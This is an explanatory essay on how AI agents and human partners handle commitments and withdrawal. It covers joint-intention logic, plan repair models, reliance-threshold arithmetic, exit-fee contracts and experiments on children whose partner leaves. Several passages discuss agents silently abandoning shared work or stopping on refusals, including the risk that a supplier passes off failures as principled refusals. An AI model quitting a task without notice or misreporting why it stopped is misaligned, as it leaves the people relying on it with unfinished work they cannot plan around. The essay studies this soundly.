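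The rule permits few reasons for stopping, and a better offer isn't one of them. An agent that leaves the migration to repair the website therefore breaks the rule, unless q allows for it. Levesque and colleagues say in a footnote that it would be better to let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a higher priority. Fraudulent billing doesn't make the payment table impossible to copy, so an agent that refuses to copy it has a permitted reason only if q includes something like "the work is honest".

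The parties can put almost anything into the condition q, including an expiry date. If an agent always stops at medical records, they could make the whole undertaking conditional on there being none. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, specifies that a member who privately discovers that q has failed must also make this mutually believed. So even if an administrator already knows that the agent stops at medical records, the agent must still tell the administrator when it finds one.

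### The scout that crashed

Tambe had seen teams run into trouble without such a rule. Each team member was a program that flew one helicopter in a military training simulator. A company of up to eight would fly to a holding point and wait while one or two scouts went ahead to inspect the battle position. Programmers had written the coordination by hand for each situation. For example, a scout had to message the waiting helicopters after inspecting the position.

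In one run, the only scout flew into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. In another, only one helicopter, a scout, reached the holding point. It still inspected the position, then waited for a company that no longer existed. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. These failures occurred in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, and each patch fixed only a case the programmers had already seen.

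Tambe's replacement, STEAM, is a set of about 300 general rules built on joint persistent goals. Under these rules, the commander could not have left until it had established with its teammates that the engagement was over, so they would have known to leave too.

A duty to report doesn't help when the scout crashes, because a crashed helicopter can't send messages, so its teammates have to detect the failure themselves. STEAM therefore has each pilot track whether its teammates still intend to do their steps and still can. If a step can't be done because the pilot responsible for it has failed, the team adopts a joint goal of replanning, and another pilot may volunteer for the role. An AI agent that decides to stop and ends its session without telling anyone is like the commander, and its developer could train it to report first. An agent that its supplier switches off partway through a task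 is like the scout, and the administrator will need her own way to detect that it has stopped.

### Conventions and the life of a commitment

Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and Conventions*, had already separated commitments, which are pledges to undertake a specified course of action, from conventions, which are means of monitoring commitments as circumstances change. The scout's company needed both. The agent's undertaking to copy the tables is a commitment. A convention might be that it posts a line of progress every half hour and the administrator's phone rings if two in a row are missing. The agent owes her the same work with or without the alarm, but if the agent stops, the alarm limits her loss to an hour on Sunday morning when she might otherwise lose the whole night. Levesque and colleagues in effect build one convention, the duty to report, into the definition of a joint commitment.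 Separating commitments from conventions lets a team choose a stricter convention for a less dependable partner.

Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, described what can happen to a commitment between its beginning and its end. As in Tang and colleagues' account, each commitment has a debtor and a creditor.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | In the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The debtor now owes the action | The agent undertakes to copy every table by Sunday night |
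| Discharge | Debtor | The debtor does what it owed | The agent copies the last table |
| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ends with the action undone | The agent announces that it will not convert the payment table |
| Release | Creditor | The creditor lets the debtor off | The administrator decides to leave the payment table where it is |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another party becomes the debtor | The agent passes the payment table to a second agent |

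The table stays uncopied whether the agent cancels its commitment or the administrator releases it, but only a release has the administrator's consent. Singh leaves each group to decide whether a debtor, the agent that made the commitment, may cancel, and the group may attach a penalty. Delegation also needs a rule, because the administrator will want to know whether the first agent is still responsible to her if the agent that takes over the task fails.

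A silent lapse matches none of these operations. Nobody has cancelled or released the promise to check the counts on Monday, so a record based on Singh's operations still shows it as open after the deadline, and a very simple program could find it. The record is also easier to audit than a joint persistent goal. Whether an agent holds a weak goal depends on its beliefs and desires, which the administrator can't inspect. Singh's operations are public acts, so she can read them in the messages if the agent and its tools log them. The agent must read them too, because if it loses track of a release, it will keep converting a table that nobody wants.

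### Repair, replan or abandon

These rules cover what an agent owes others once it has given up. They are less helpful for deciding whether to give up, since most broken plans are not strictly impossible. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) offers a rule for that decision. The rule is a theoretical model, and Tewari ran no experiments on working agents. Tewari is at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI.

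Something breaks while n actions remain. The *depth* d of the damage is the share of those actions that the agent must recheck, either because they have failed or because they depend on ones that have. It can patch the plan, draw up a new one, or abandon the goal, which includes handing it to a human. The payoffs are:

- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·δ_R(d)·n
- Replan: V − c_P − σ·δ_P·n
- Abandon: W

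V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is how far a patched plan falls short of that value. The c terms are the value lost in computing the repair or the new plan. The δ terms measure, per action, how much of the old plan each option changes. σ is the loss to other people from each unit of change, because they approved the old plan or arranged their own work around it. W is the value the agent can get by giving up.

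The value of repairing a plan falls as the damage increases, while the value of a fresh plan stays the same. There is therefore normally a threshold below which the agent repairs the plan and above which it replans, or abandons the goal if even a fresh plan is worth less than W. In Tewari's illustrative example, thirty actions remain, a finished plan is worth 40, and computing a new plan subtracts 3 from its value. The threshold is then about 32 per cent of the remaining plan if nobody else cares about changes (σ = 0). At σ = 0.25 it rises to about 65 per cent, because a patch disturbs other people less than a new plan does.

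If σ rises to 0.5 and W is set at 30, with the other figures unchanged, replanning is worth only 25, so the agent should repair up to a depth of about 64 per cent and quit beyond that. The more a change of plan disrupts other people, the sooner quitting beats replanning, because the formula penalises changing the plan but not walking away. This is a problem for anyone relying on the agent, such as the administrator, who would much rather have a different plan than half a database. A designer can correct it by setting W low enough to account for the problems the agent leaves behind, and W may be negative in Tewari's version with repeated disruptions. But W is an input to the model, and a careless choice would produce an agent that abandons its partner when she depends on the plan most.

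Tewari also considers what happens as language models make replanning almost effortless. If c_P falls towards zero and σ is zero, an agent should replan at every disturbance as long as a new plan still beats giving up. The administrator who approved the conversion rules on Friday would find different ones on Saturday and again on Sunday. She could hardly plan around the agent, even though it had never left the task. Tewari proposes penalizing the agent explicitly for each change it makes.

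When one action in a plan breaks, the number of actions to recheck depends on how the actions are linked. If the broken action is chosen at random from the plan's n actions, the expected number to recheck is 1 + R(G)/n, where R(G) counts the pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. A single chain of ten actions has 45 such pairs, so the average is 1 + 45/10 = 5.5, with a range from ten if the first action breaks to one if the last does. Two separate chains of five have 20 pairs in total, which lowers the average to 1 + 20/10 = 3. Five chains of two have 5 pairs in total, and the average falls to 1.5.

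This is a worst case, since the later actions may stand if the agent finds a substitute that does the same job as the broken one. The same arithmetic applies to a partial withdrawal. If the agent hands back one of ten actions, everything that depends on it has to wait until the administrator has done it. That delays an average of 5.5 actions, counting the one handed back, if the ten form a single chain, and 1.5 if they form five chains of two. She can arrange the tables into short chains on Friday without knowing why the agent might stop.

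Tewari's evidence is mainly numerical checks, which test whether the theorems follow from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions fit real agents. One premise has outside support from 2006 experiments by Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina, which Tewari cites. In those experiments, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions, and replanning changed 66 per cent.

### When one of three withdraws

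Levesque and colleagues define the joint persistent goal for two agents, so no team remains when one drops out. With three or more, the remaining members need to know what they still owe one another. In *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments*, Cignarale and Rincon Galeana (2026) represent commitments geometrically. Each member's own commitment is a point, a commitment shared by two members is a line between their points, and one shared by three is a filled triangle. An unfilled triangle represents three private agreements between pairs, without a commitment by the whole group.

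In their example, Alex is giving a party. Carla has said she will come, and Baldo has said he will let them know. Two triangles, with the three people as corners, represent the two possible outcomes. They share the line between Alex and Carla, who are committed to the party in both. Then Baldo stops answering. His point and the triangles disappear, but the line remains because a filled triangle always includes its edges. Alex and Carla are still jointly committed to going. Every statement of a joint commitment among all three is now false, including the statement that they are jointly committed to a party without Baldo.

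The logic also distinguishes Baldo's silence from a refusal. In a second version, the friends quarrel and he privately decides to stay at home. His point then remains on its own, with a commitment not to go that he owes only to himself. Alex has to decide how much food to buy, and can plan more easily around someone who has said no than around someone who hasn't answered.

An operation called the *link* picks out the commitments that the other members would still have among themselves if a given member dropped out. A team could run it before starting work. In the migration, it might show that the administrator and the database vendor would still be committed to a Monday switchover without the agent, but not whether they could carry it out. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana also assume that members are faithful to their commitments, and leave unfaithful members to future work.

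In the convoy, A takes silence to mean that B is still following, whereas in the simplicial logic, each update keeps only the commitments that members restate, and the rest lapse. The convoy's default requires fewer messages and suits partners who can be counted on to say when they are dropping out. The simplicial default seems safer for a partner that may vanish between messages, though members must keep confirming their commitments.

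### Agents that do not know they have stopped

Levesque and colleagues explicitly assume that members can always reach the correct mutual belief. They set aside the case in which a member finds that it cannot get through to the others. They also need the member to notice that it has dropped the goal, since the duty to report begins with a private discovery. The crashed scout cannot get through to the others, and an AI agent can both lose contact and fail to notice that it has dropped the goal.

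When work runs over days or weeks, an agent has many chances to miss that a shared goal has become pointless. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) point out that goals, plans and roles can stay in a team's files while their significance changes. Suppose a team writes a plan on Friday and decides on Monday to do something else. An agent that opens the project on Tuesday finds Friday's plan and follows it. It doesn't know that the goal has become pointless, so it has nothing to report. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts apart and has to rebuild it. They suggest checkpoints at the moments that matter most. In the migration, the obvious checkpoint is just before the agent redirects invoicing. Their framework draws on studies of two teams and on their own experience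 of working with agents, and nobody has yet tested whether following it prevents breakdowns.

A model update can also replace an agent with what is in effect a different one under the same name. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a new system prompt or a change in the agent's memory can do the same, sometimes without the user's knowledge. The version that accepted the goal on Friday never gave it up, and if Sunday's version never had it, neither has a duty to tell the administrator anything.

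Levesque and colleagues mention that q can include an expiry date, which may be part of the answer because a date passes whether or not anyone sends a message. The administrator and the agent could agree on Friday that its commitment runs until six on Saturday morning and that it must renew every six hours after that. If no renewal arrives, she is free to bring in a substitute, even if the agent has crashed or lost track of its commitment. But if a renewal gets lost on the way, she would start a second agent while the first was still writing to the same database. The agreement must therefore also require the agent to stop writing if it receives no acknowledgement of its renewal. An agent that has lost track of the agreement can't be trusted to do that, so the database should refuse it access once the time is up.

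## Calculating when to rely on a partner that may leave

If the agent's commitment has an expiry date, the administrator knows when she may bring in a substitute. But to decide on Friday whether to give the agent the job at all, she needs to compare what she can expect with and without it.

Say that a migration they complete together is worth 10 to her. Working alone is worth 4, because she would convert fewer tables and lose her weekend. If the agent leaves midway, she ends up at −6, with two databases that disagree. The units are arbitrary. If the agent stays to the end with probability p, relying on it is better on average when

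10p − 6(1 − p) > 4, so 16p > 10, so p > 0.625.

That is her reliance threshold. Writing S for joint success, A for working alone and L for being left, the general formula is

p* = (A − L) / (S − L).

The numerator is what she loses if she relies on an agent that leaves, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Multiplying all three payoffs by ten doesn't change the threshold, so a bigger migration requires a more dependable agent only if the agent's leaving would be disproportionately bad.

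Her payoffs may also differ from her employer's. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who saves effort by delegating to an AI, while the institution has more at stake in the result. It shows that delegation can suit the worker but harm the institution. If the company loses 16 when the agent leaves and she loses 6, the company's threshold is 20/26, or about 0.77. An agent that stays 70 per cent of the time is good enough for her but not for the company.

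### What notice and predictability are worth

If the agent warns her early enough, she can still do most of the work herself. Suppose she ends up with 3, one less than if she had worked alone. The condition becomes 10p + 3(1 − p) > 4, and the threshold falls to 1/7, about 0.14. She could sensibly rely on an agent that leaves four times out of five, as long as it always warns her in time. If it warns her only half the times it leaves, her average payoff when it leaves is −1.5, and the threshold is about 0.48.

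Predictability helps in a different way. An agent might always stop on 30 per cent of tasks, the ones with medical records, and never on the rest. If the administrator knows only the percentage, she relies on it every time and averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2. If she knows which tasks they are, she does those alone and averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The agent behaves the same in both cases, so the gain of 3 comes entirely from what she knows. A list of the agent's stopping conditions is therefore worth at most 3 per task to her.

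With early notice and no list, she would have reached 7.9, which is almost as good. Notice may be easier to ask for when a developer can't say in advance what will make an agent stop.

The list adds the most value, 3.75 per task, when the agent is right at the threshold. It adds only 0.5 for an agent that stays on 95 per cent of tasks, because that agent seldom leaves anyway. For one that stays on 10 per cent, it adds 0.6, because without the list she would do everything herself.

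Real lists will contain mistakes. Suppose this one catches 24 of the 30 tasks in a hundred on which the agent will stop, but also flags 7 of the 70 on which it won't. If she does the flagged tasks alone, she averages about 7.2, still much better than 5.2. If she also has reliable early notice, she should give the agent the flagged tasks too, because it will finish 7 of the 31, or 23 per cent, which is above the new threshold of 14 per cent. Doing them alone would lower her average from 7.9 to 7.7. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) accordingly defines the value of a signal as its worth to someone who used it optimally, and notes that people may give an AI's recommendations too much or too little weight.

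These calculations assume the administrator knows p, but she can learn it only by relying on the agent. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) uses 324 scenarios to test how well AI models judge imperfect partners, and there too, delegating reveals a partner's strengths while taking over hides them. If every value of p seems equally likely to her at first, her estimate is one half. That is below the threshold of 0.625, so if she follows the threshold strictly, she will never try the agent or learn p. A trial leaves her 2 worse off on average than working alone. If the agent completes it, which she thinks is as likely as not, her estimate rises to two thirds and relying is worth about 4.67 per task. The trial is therefore worthwhile if more than six similar jobs will follow, or fewer if she can run it on a small task. After a major model update, she may have to start again.

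### Longer tasks and checkpoints

If the agent has a 98 per cent chance of staying through each step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, it finishes n steps with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.67 for 20 steps and 0.36 for 50. With the original payoffs, it passes the threshold of 0.625 for tasks of up to 23 steps. Raising the chance per step to 99 per cent extends that limit to 46 steps. Early notice helps more, raising the limit to 96 steps for an agent with a 98 per cent chance per step.

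On a 50-step task without notice, relying on the agent is worth about −0.2, compared with the 4 she would get alone. She can change this by dividing the work into pieces that are useful by themselves, such as by moving one department at a time and checking that it can work on the new database before going on. If each piece carries its share of the payoffs, the agent or a substitute is available again for the next piece, and each check between pieces lowers her payoff by 0.3, the results are as follows.

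| Pieces | Steps in each | Chance of finishing a piece | Expected payoff before checks | Expected payoff after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.36 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.60 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.82 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.90 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.96 | 9.4 | 2.2 |

Five pieces are about right here, since with twenty-five she would spend the weekend checking. If an agent leaves for good and she has no substitute, she must do the remaining pieces alone, and the yield before checks with five pieces drops from 7.1 to about 6.1.

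The finished pieces of the task have to be usable on their own. A file that records which tables the agent has copied lets a substitute continue from where the agent stopped, but it doesn't let the company send invoices on Monday.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which may be false in several ways. For example, the agent might finish two thirds of 20-step tasks because a third of all tasks contain something that stops it early and the rest contain nothing that would. It would then finish two thirds of 50-step tasks too, and she could rely on it for tasks of any length. Restarting it on the tasks that stop it would be pointless, because it would hit the same obstacle again.

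The value of a backup also depends on whether it fails independently of the first agent. Two agents that each stay with probability 0.6 are both below the threshold. If they fail independently and the second can take over without loss, the probability that at least one stays is 0.84. If they share a supplier and only fail together, that probability is still 0.6. The American directive of June 2026, for example, took away two of Anthropic's models at the same time.

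The best data on how risk changes with task length come from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks for which it has estimated how long a human would need. The data are only a rough guide to withdrawal, because they also count failures where the agent kept working but got the task wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks on which models succeeded half the time were four to six times as long as those on which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure per unit of task length, which is equivalent to the 98-per-cent model. With a constant risk, the tasks in the first group would be only about three times as long.

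Ord abandoned the constant-risk model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis had persuaded him that the risk falls as a task proceeds, and that the model was therefore too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. The correction matters most to the administrator if she gets notice. If her agent still has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps, but the risk falls at roughly the rate Ord reports, the agent passes the 0.625 threshold on tasks of up to about 18 steps instead of 23. With early notice, it passes on tasks of up to about 190 steps instead of 96.

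The curves may not show that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this shape could also come from tasks that each have a constant risk, high for some and low for others, or even from tasks whose risk rises as the agent works. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so they can't by themselves show which explanation is right. The answer matters for checkpoints because, if an agent does become safer as it works, every restart sends it back to the riskiest part of the task.

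Zhao's own experiments suggest the opposite. An open model, Qwen3-8B, had to work through a chain of small sums in which each answer fed into the next. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When a later experiment gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short task. A second model showed the same decline on early steps at greater lengths. These were errors on artificial sums, and withdrawals from office work may not follow the same pattern. Still, the results give the administrator a reason to test the agent on jobs as long as those she has in mind, and to check each piece before handing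 over the next, since restarting from a wrong value would carry the mistake forward.

### When a lower threshold is bad news

If the administrator relies on the agent for a year, she may lose some of her own skill at migrations (the evidence on whether people do comes later). Working alone might then be worth 2 instead of 4, and being left midway −8 instead of −6. The threshold falls to (2 + 8)/(10 + 8), or about 0.56. Her rule now favors relying on the agent more strongly, even though working alone and being left midway have both become worse and no outcome has improved.

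With an agent that stays 60 per cent of the time, relying on it was worth 3.6 before her skills faded and working alone was worth 4, so she worked alone. Afterwards, relying on it is worth 2.8 and working alone is worth 2, so she relies on it. An observer who saw only her choices might wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

Losing skill doesn't always lower the threshold. If it had pushed the value of being left below about −11.3, the threshold would have risen, because the loss would then have hurt her more as an abandoned partner than as someone working alone. In either case, the threshold only ranks the options she has today. It doesn't show how well off she is or whether she should have let those options deteriorate.

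To decide that, she has to compare whole policies. With an agent that stays 70 per cent of the time, always relying on it is worth 5.2 per task while she keeps her skills and 4.6 once she has lost them. If doing every fifth migration by hand were enough to keep them, she would average 4.96. She could do nearly half by hand and still average more than 4.6. In the short run, each manual migration looks like a mistake because it is worth 4 when relying on the agent would have been worth 5.2, and a manager who reviews them one at a time may well stop them.

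### The stag hunt

Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Game theorists turned this into a two-player game called the stag hunt. With the administrator's payoffs, the hunters get 10 each if both stay, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 4 whatever the other does, and one who waits for the stag alone gets −6. Each should hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if the other won't, so either pattern can last once both expect it.

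A hunter who has no idea what the other will do should treat the chances that the other waits for the stag as even. One half is below the threshold of 0.625, so both take the hare, which game theorists call the risk-dominant choice. Early notice lowers the threshold to one in seven, so the same hunter should then wait for the stag.

Each hunter's p is a belief about whether the other will stay, and the other is forming the same kind of belief about the first. So talking helps, because if each says "I'll stay" and the other believes it, both have more reason to stay. With an agent that always stops at medical records, the administrator can find out what p is, but she can't raise it by being loyal.

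The agent's supplier is more like a fellow hunter in a stag hunt. The supplier will pay for spare servers and advance warnings if enough customers plan their work around the agent, and customers will plan around it if the supplier provides them. Both sides can settle for the hare, the safer, smaller reward, where customers use the agent only for jobs they could easily finish themselves and the supplier sees no demand for a more reliable service.

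### Contracts with a price for leaving

A binding contract would keep both hunters at their posts, but it would also stop them from leaving for something much better. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies a compromise for software agents that negotiate on behalf of different owners. Either party may leave at any time by paying the other a fee set when they signed. The fee determines the strength of the commitment, from none at zero to nearly absolute when the fee is high.

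The usual alternative to an exit fee is a contingency contract, which lists the events that excuse a party. Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why such lists work badly. The parties may not know all the events that matter, the number of possible combinations grows quickly, and if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about whether it happened. An exit fee avoids all three problems because the party that leaves doesn't have to give a reason.

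In one of their examples, a customer expects to pay anywhere from 0 to 100 to get a job done elsewhere, or 50 on average. A supplier with room for one job expects other offers of anywhere from 0 to 110, or 55 on average. No binding price suits both, because the customer won't pay more than 50 and the supplier won't take less than 55. If they instead agree on a price of 52.5, and the customer can leave by paying 30 and the supplier by paying 20, the customer's expected cost falls to about 46 and the supplier's expected income rises to about 62. Each has a reasonably secure deal but can still take an unusually good offer.

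They get this result even though both behave strategically. Suppose the supplier must declare first whether it is leaving, and it has an offer of 80. Leaving would bring it 60 after the fee, more than the 52.5 it would get if both stayed. But there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the customer will leave, in which case the supplier would collect 30 and also take the offer of 80. Staying is therefore worth about 65, so the supplier stays. In this example it leaves only for offers above about 87, whereas it would leave for anything above 72.5 if it ignored what the customer might do. As a result, some contracts continue even when both parties would be better off out of them.

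An administrator with a stalled agent might reason similarly. On Sunday morning it may be sensible to take the work back at once, but she receives the fee if she waits until the agent has formally failed.

She is also in a weaker position than that supplier, which still has its outside offer when the customer leaves. Sandholm and Lesser examine a version in which one party must turn down a sure alternative before learning whether the other will stay. If that party's remaining options are poor enough, an exit fee doesn't make possible any deal that a binding contract couldn't, or improve on any binding contract that both would accept. The party left behind then loses more than the other gains by leaving. A half-finished migration looks very much like that case.

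Still, a fee would protect her. In the original example, a fee of 9 raises her outcome from −6 to 3 when the agent leaves, the same as early notice does. A fee of 10 raises it to 4, which is what she gets working alone. Relying on the agent can then no longer leave her worse off, so her threshold drops to zero.

The supplier would pay the fee, since the agent has no money. If the agent leaves 30 per cent of the time, a fee of 10 costs the supplier 3 per task on average, and it will probably add 3 to its price. The administrator's average then falls from 8.2 back to 5.2, where she began, though without the risk of a ruinous weekend. The gain is larger if the supplier, the party most likely to know when the agent will stop, can tell beforehand which tasks the agent won't finish. The fee then gives the supplier a motive to reveal this by turning those tasks down on Friday. The administrator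 would do them herself, nobody would pay a fee, and she would actually get the average of 8.2.

The supplier might also avoid fees by making its agents so persistent that they keep working despite fraudulent invoices, or after they have stopped making progress. The contract could exempt refusals on principle, but then the supplier would be tempted to describe every failure as a principled refusal, and the administrator would have trouble proving otherwise. This is the third of Sandholm and Lesser's objections to contingency contracts.

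They suggest cancellation fees that rise with time, mainly to stop negotiating programs from endlessly making and cancelling the same deals. In a migration, the fee would have to match the harm caused by the partner leaving. That harm is greatest in the middle of the job, so the fee should fall again towards the end, when the administrator could finish the last few tables by hand.

### Measuring whether people rely appropriately

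The threshold marks when someone should rely on a partner. Researchers studying whether people do so have mostly looked at a simpler situation, in which an AI gives advice and a person accepts or rejects it. They don't agree on what to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies and found three competing views. Ten studies took the traditional view, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Another ten compared people's decisions before and after the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one such measure, the share of initially wrong answers that people correct when the AI is right. The remaining two examined how strongly the AI shifts people's decisions towards good or bad answers.

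Under all three, whether a decision was right depends on how it turned out, so the administrator who relied on an agent with a 95 per cent record made a mistake if the agent happened to fail that weekend. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) objects that a definition of appropriate reliance must account for what the person could have known when deciding.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a measure on that principle. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. They then calculate two reference points. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the human. The benchmark is what a perfectly rational person would achieve with the information available in each case. Any shortfall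 from the benchmark divides into two parts:

- *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.
- *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The framework concerns advice, but it also applies to the agent that stops on 30 per cent of tasks. Always relying on the agent gives a baseline of 5.2, and the benchmark is 8.2 if the administrator has the list of stopping conditions. Someone who uses the agent on 90 per cent of tasks, including all the safe ones, averages 6.2, and the shortfall of 2 from the benchmark is entirely reliance loss. Someone who uses it on exactly 70 per cent of tasks, the ideal share, but picks them at random averages about 4.8, which is worse than always relying on it. Without the list, the benchmark drops to 5.2, and the right policy is to always rely on the agent, even though this goes wrong on three tasks in ten.

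This distinction changed the interpretation of at least one well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions along with an AI's answers, and found that adding explanations didn't improve the results. They suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it somewhat too much, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. A general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, but information about where it tends to fail might have. In another reanalysis, of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing from considering the participants' judgments as well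 as the AI's.

A successor paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), measures how much a particular piece of information could still add to a person's decisions. The measure is the best payoff achievable by using the person's existing decisions together with the new information, minus the best payoff achievable from those decisions alone. In an online experiment, people improved more when the AI's predictions contained more information that their own judgments lacked, and improved further when an explanation pointed out which features of a case carried that information. By this measure, a supplier's list of stopping conditions is worth 3 per task to an administrator who has been relying on the agent blindly, and nothing to one who has already learnt to keep medical records away from it.

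## Experiments on people whose human or robot partner leaves

The calculations so far assume that when a partner leaves, the administrator loses some points, revises her estimate and carries on. People may also protest, wait in case the partner comes back, want someone to reprimand it, or forgive it after hearing why it left. These reactions can change how much they lose. Someone who waits for a partner that isn't coming back loses time she could have spent on her fallback, and someone who never again works with a partner that usually stays loses the benefit of relying on it.

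### When a playmate walks off

Much of the evidence about human partners comes from small children, who by the age of three seem to know that they can't just walk away from a shared game. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, describe a 2009 experiment by Gräfenhain and others in which a child and an adult agreed to play together and a second adult then offered the child a more attractive game. Two-year-olds simply left, but three-year-olds hesitated, looked at the first adult, and often handed over the tool they had been using or apologised. They did this much more than children who had made no agreement.

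An agreement to work together also makes children more likely to help a partner who falls behind. In *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had some three-year-olds agree to assemble a puzzle with a puppet, while others worked on their own puzzle beside the puppet. The children who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it, and take over its part when necessary, but they were not clearly more likely to split the rewards equally.

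Children of this age also respond differently depending on why a partner stops. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2017), in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, studied 72 pairs of three-year-olds playing a game that stopped partway through. To win a marble and feed it to a toy elephant, the children had to pull two ropes at the same time. According to BOLD Science's *Even three-year-olds have a keen sense of fairness*, the researchers taught some partners a different way to feed the elephant, so they stopped playing the agreed game. Other partners appeared not to know the rules, and in the remaining pairs the equipment broke. The children protested when the partner seemed to defect, and later told on her. They taught the partner who seemed ignorant, and they blamed the equipment when it broke.

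The children who seemed to defect were doing what an adult had taught them and had not decided to let their partners down. Their partners' protests therefore depended on how the stop looked. An administrator whose AI agent stops with a one-line message is in a similar position, because a refusal, a missing permission and a crash may look much the same on her screen.

The 2019 experiment tested what a partner should say when it leaves. The participants were 144 children in a German city, half of them about three and a half years old and half about five and a half. Each child and a puppet agreed, with a high five, to collect beads for bracelets together. Three large cylinders held ten beads each, but one player had to push the cylinder up while the other reached in. A child working alone could get only ten beads, one from each of ten small cylinders.

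While the child was holding up a large cylinder, the puppet left for the rest of the game. It either walked out in silence, said it had forgotten something and had to go, or gave that reason and asked whether that was okay. The percentages below are for three-year-olds first and five-year-olds second.

| How the puppet left | Children who protested | Wanted an adult to scold the puppet | Said the puppet deserved a bracelet |
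|---|---|---|---|
| In silence | 83 / 42 | 50 / 75 | 67 / 46 |
| Announced it was going | 38 / 17 | 67 / 58 | 75 / 50 |
| Asked, and the child agreed | 8 / 8 | 25 / 17 | 92 / 79 |

The children lost the same number of beads in all three cases, so the differences in their reactions come from how the puppet left. Announcing the departure reduced protest at the time, but afterwards the children judged the puppet about as harshly as if it had said nothing. Kachel and colleagues write that they don't know why. Neither the announcement nor the question came early enough to count as notice, because the child already had both hands on the cylinder. The question did add release, which Gilbert insists on and which seems to matter to children.

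Children who had agreed to the puppet's leaving also started on the small cylinders sooner. The others waited longer, apparently expecting it to return. Another 28 children, 24 of them three-year-olds, never started on the small cylinders, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. An agent that asks its partner to release it might therefore save that partner some time, even if it doesn't reduce the work, provided it makes clear that it isn't coming back.

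The case for asking is probably somewhat weaker than the table suggests. The researchers excluded six children who refused to let the puppet go, because the procedure could not continue. If those six count as protesters, 10 of 54 children (19 per cent) objected when the puppet asked, compared with 13 of 48 (27 per cent) when it only announced that it was going. A partner that asks and leaves anyway after hearing "no" may also cause more resentment than one that never asked, but the experiment didn't examine this.

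Although the children blamed the puppet, how it left made no reliable difference to how many beads they shared with it, or to whether they chose it or a second puppet for the next game. A person who is angry at a partner may therefore still rely on it.

It is also unclear how much the children understood. Chennells and Michael (2022), in *Breaking the right way*, cite a 1988 study by Mant and Perner about a boy, Peter, who doesn't turn up to go swimming with Fiona. In one version he had agreed to meet her, and in the other he had not. Among children aged five to ten, only the oldest, at about nine and a half, thought him naughtier for breaking an agreement. A three-year-old who protests when a puppet leaves may therefore be responding to something simpler than a broken commitment. Only two of the protests in the 2019 experiment used normative language, and a remark such as "But I can't do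 it alone" could simply express dismay.

A good reason for leaving may make little difference to children this young. Kachel and colleagues had predicted that children would protest less if the puppet left for something urgent and moral, such as saving a drowning puppy. *Should I stay or should I go* tested a similar idea with 60 three-year-olds, whose partner interrupted a repeated joint activity either to help someone in distress or just to have fun. The children reacted similarly to both, and some released the partner unprompted, whatever the motive. The game involved no spoken agreement, so the children may have had less to excuse.

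### Why adults expect a partner to stay

Researchers studying adults have mostly asked what makes someone stay at a shared task. One possible factor is how closely the partners' work fits together. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *Observing Joint Action*, showed 219 American adults two short videos in which Thomas, on his way home, helps his neighbour Peter clear a pile of sand. In the first video, the men form a chain, with one filling a bucket and the other emptying it. In the second, each man carries his own bucket. Viewers estimated that Thomas would go on helping for about 32 minutes in the chain and 29 minutes when the men worked separately.

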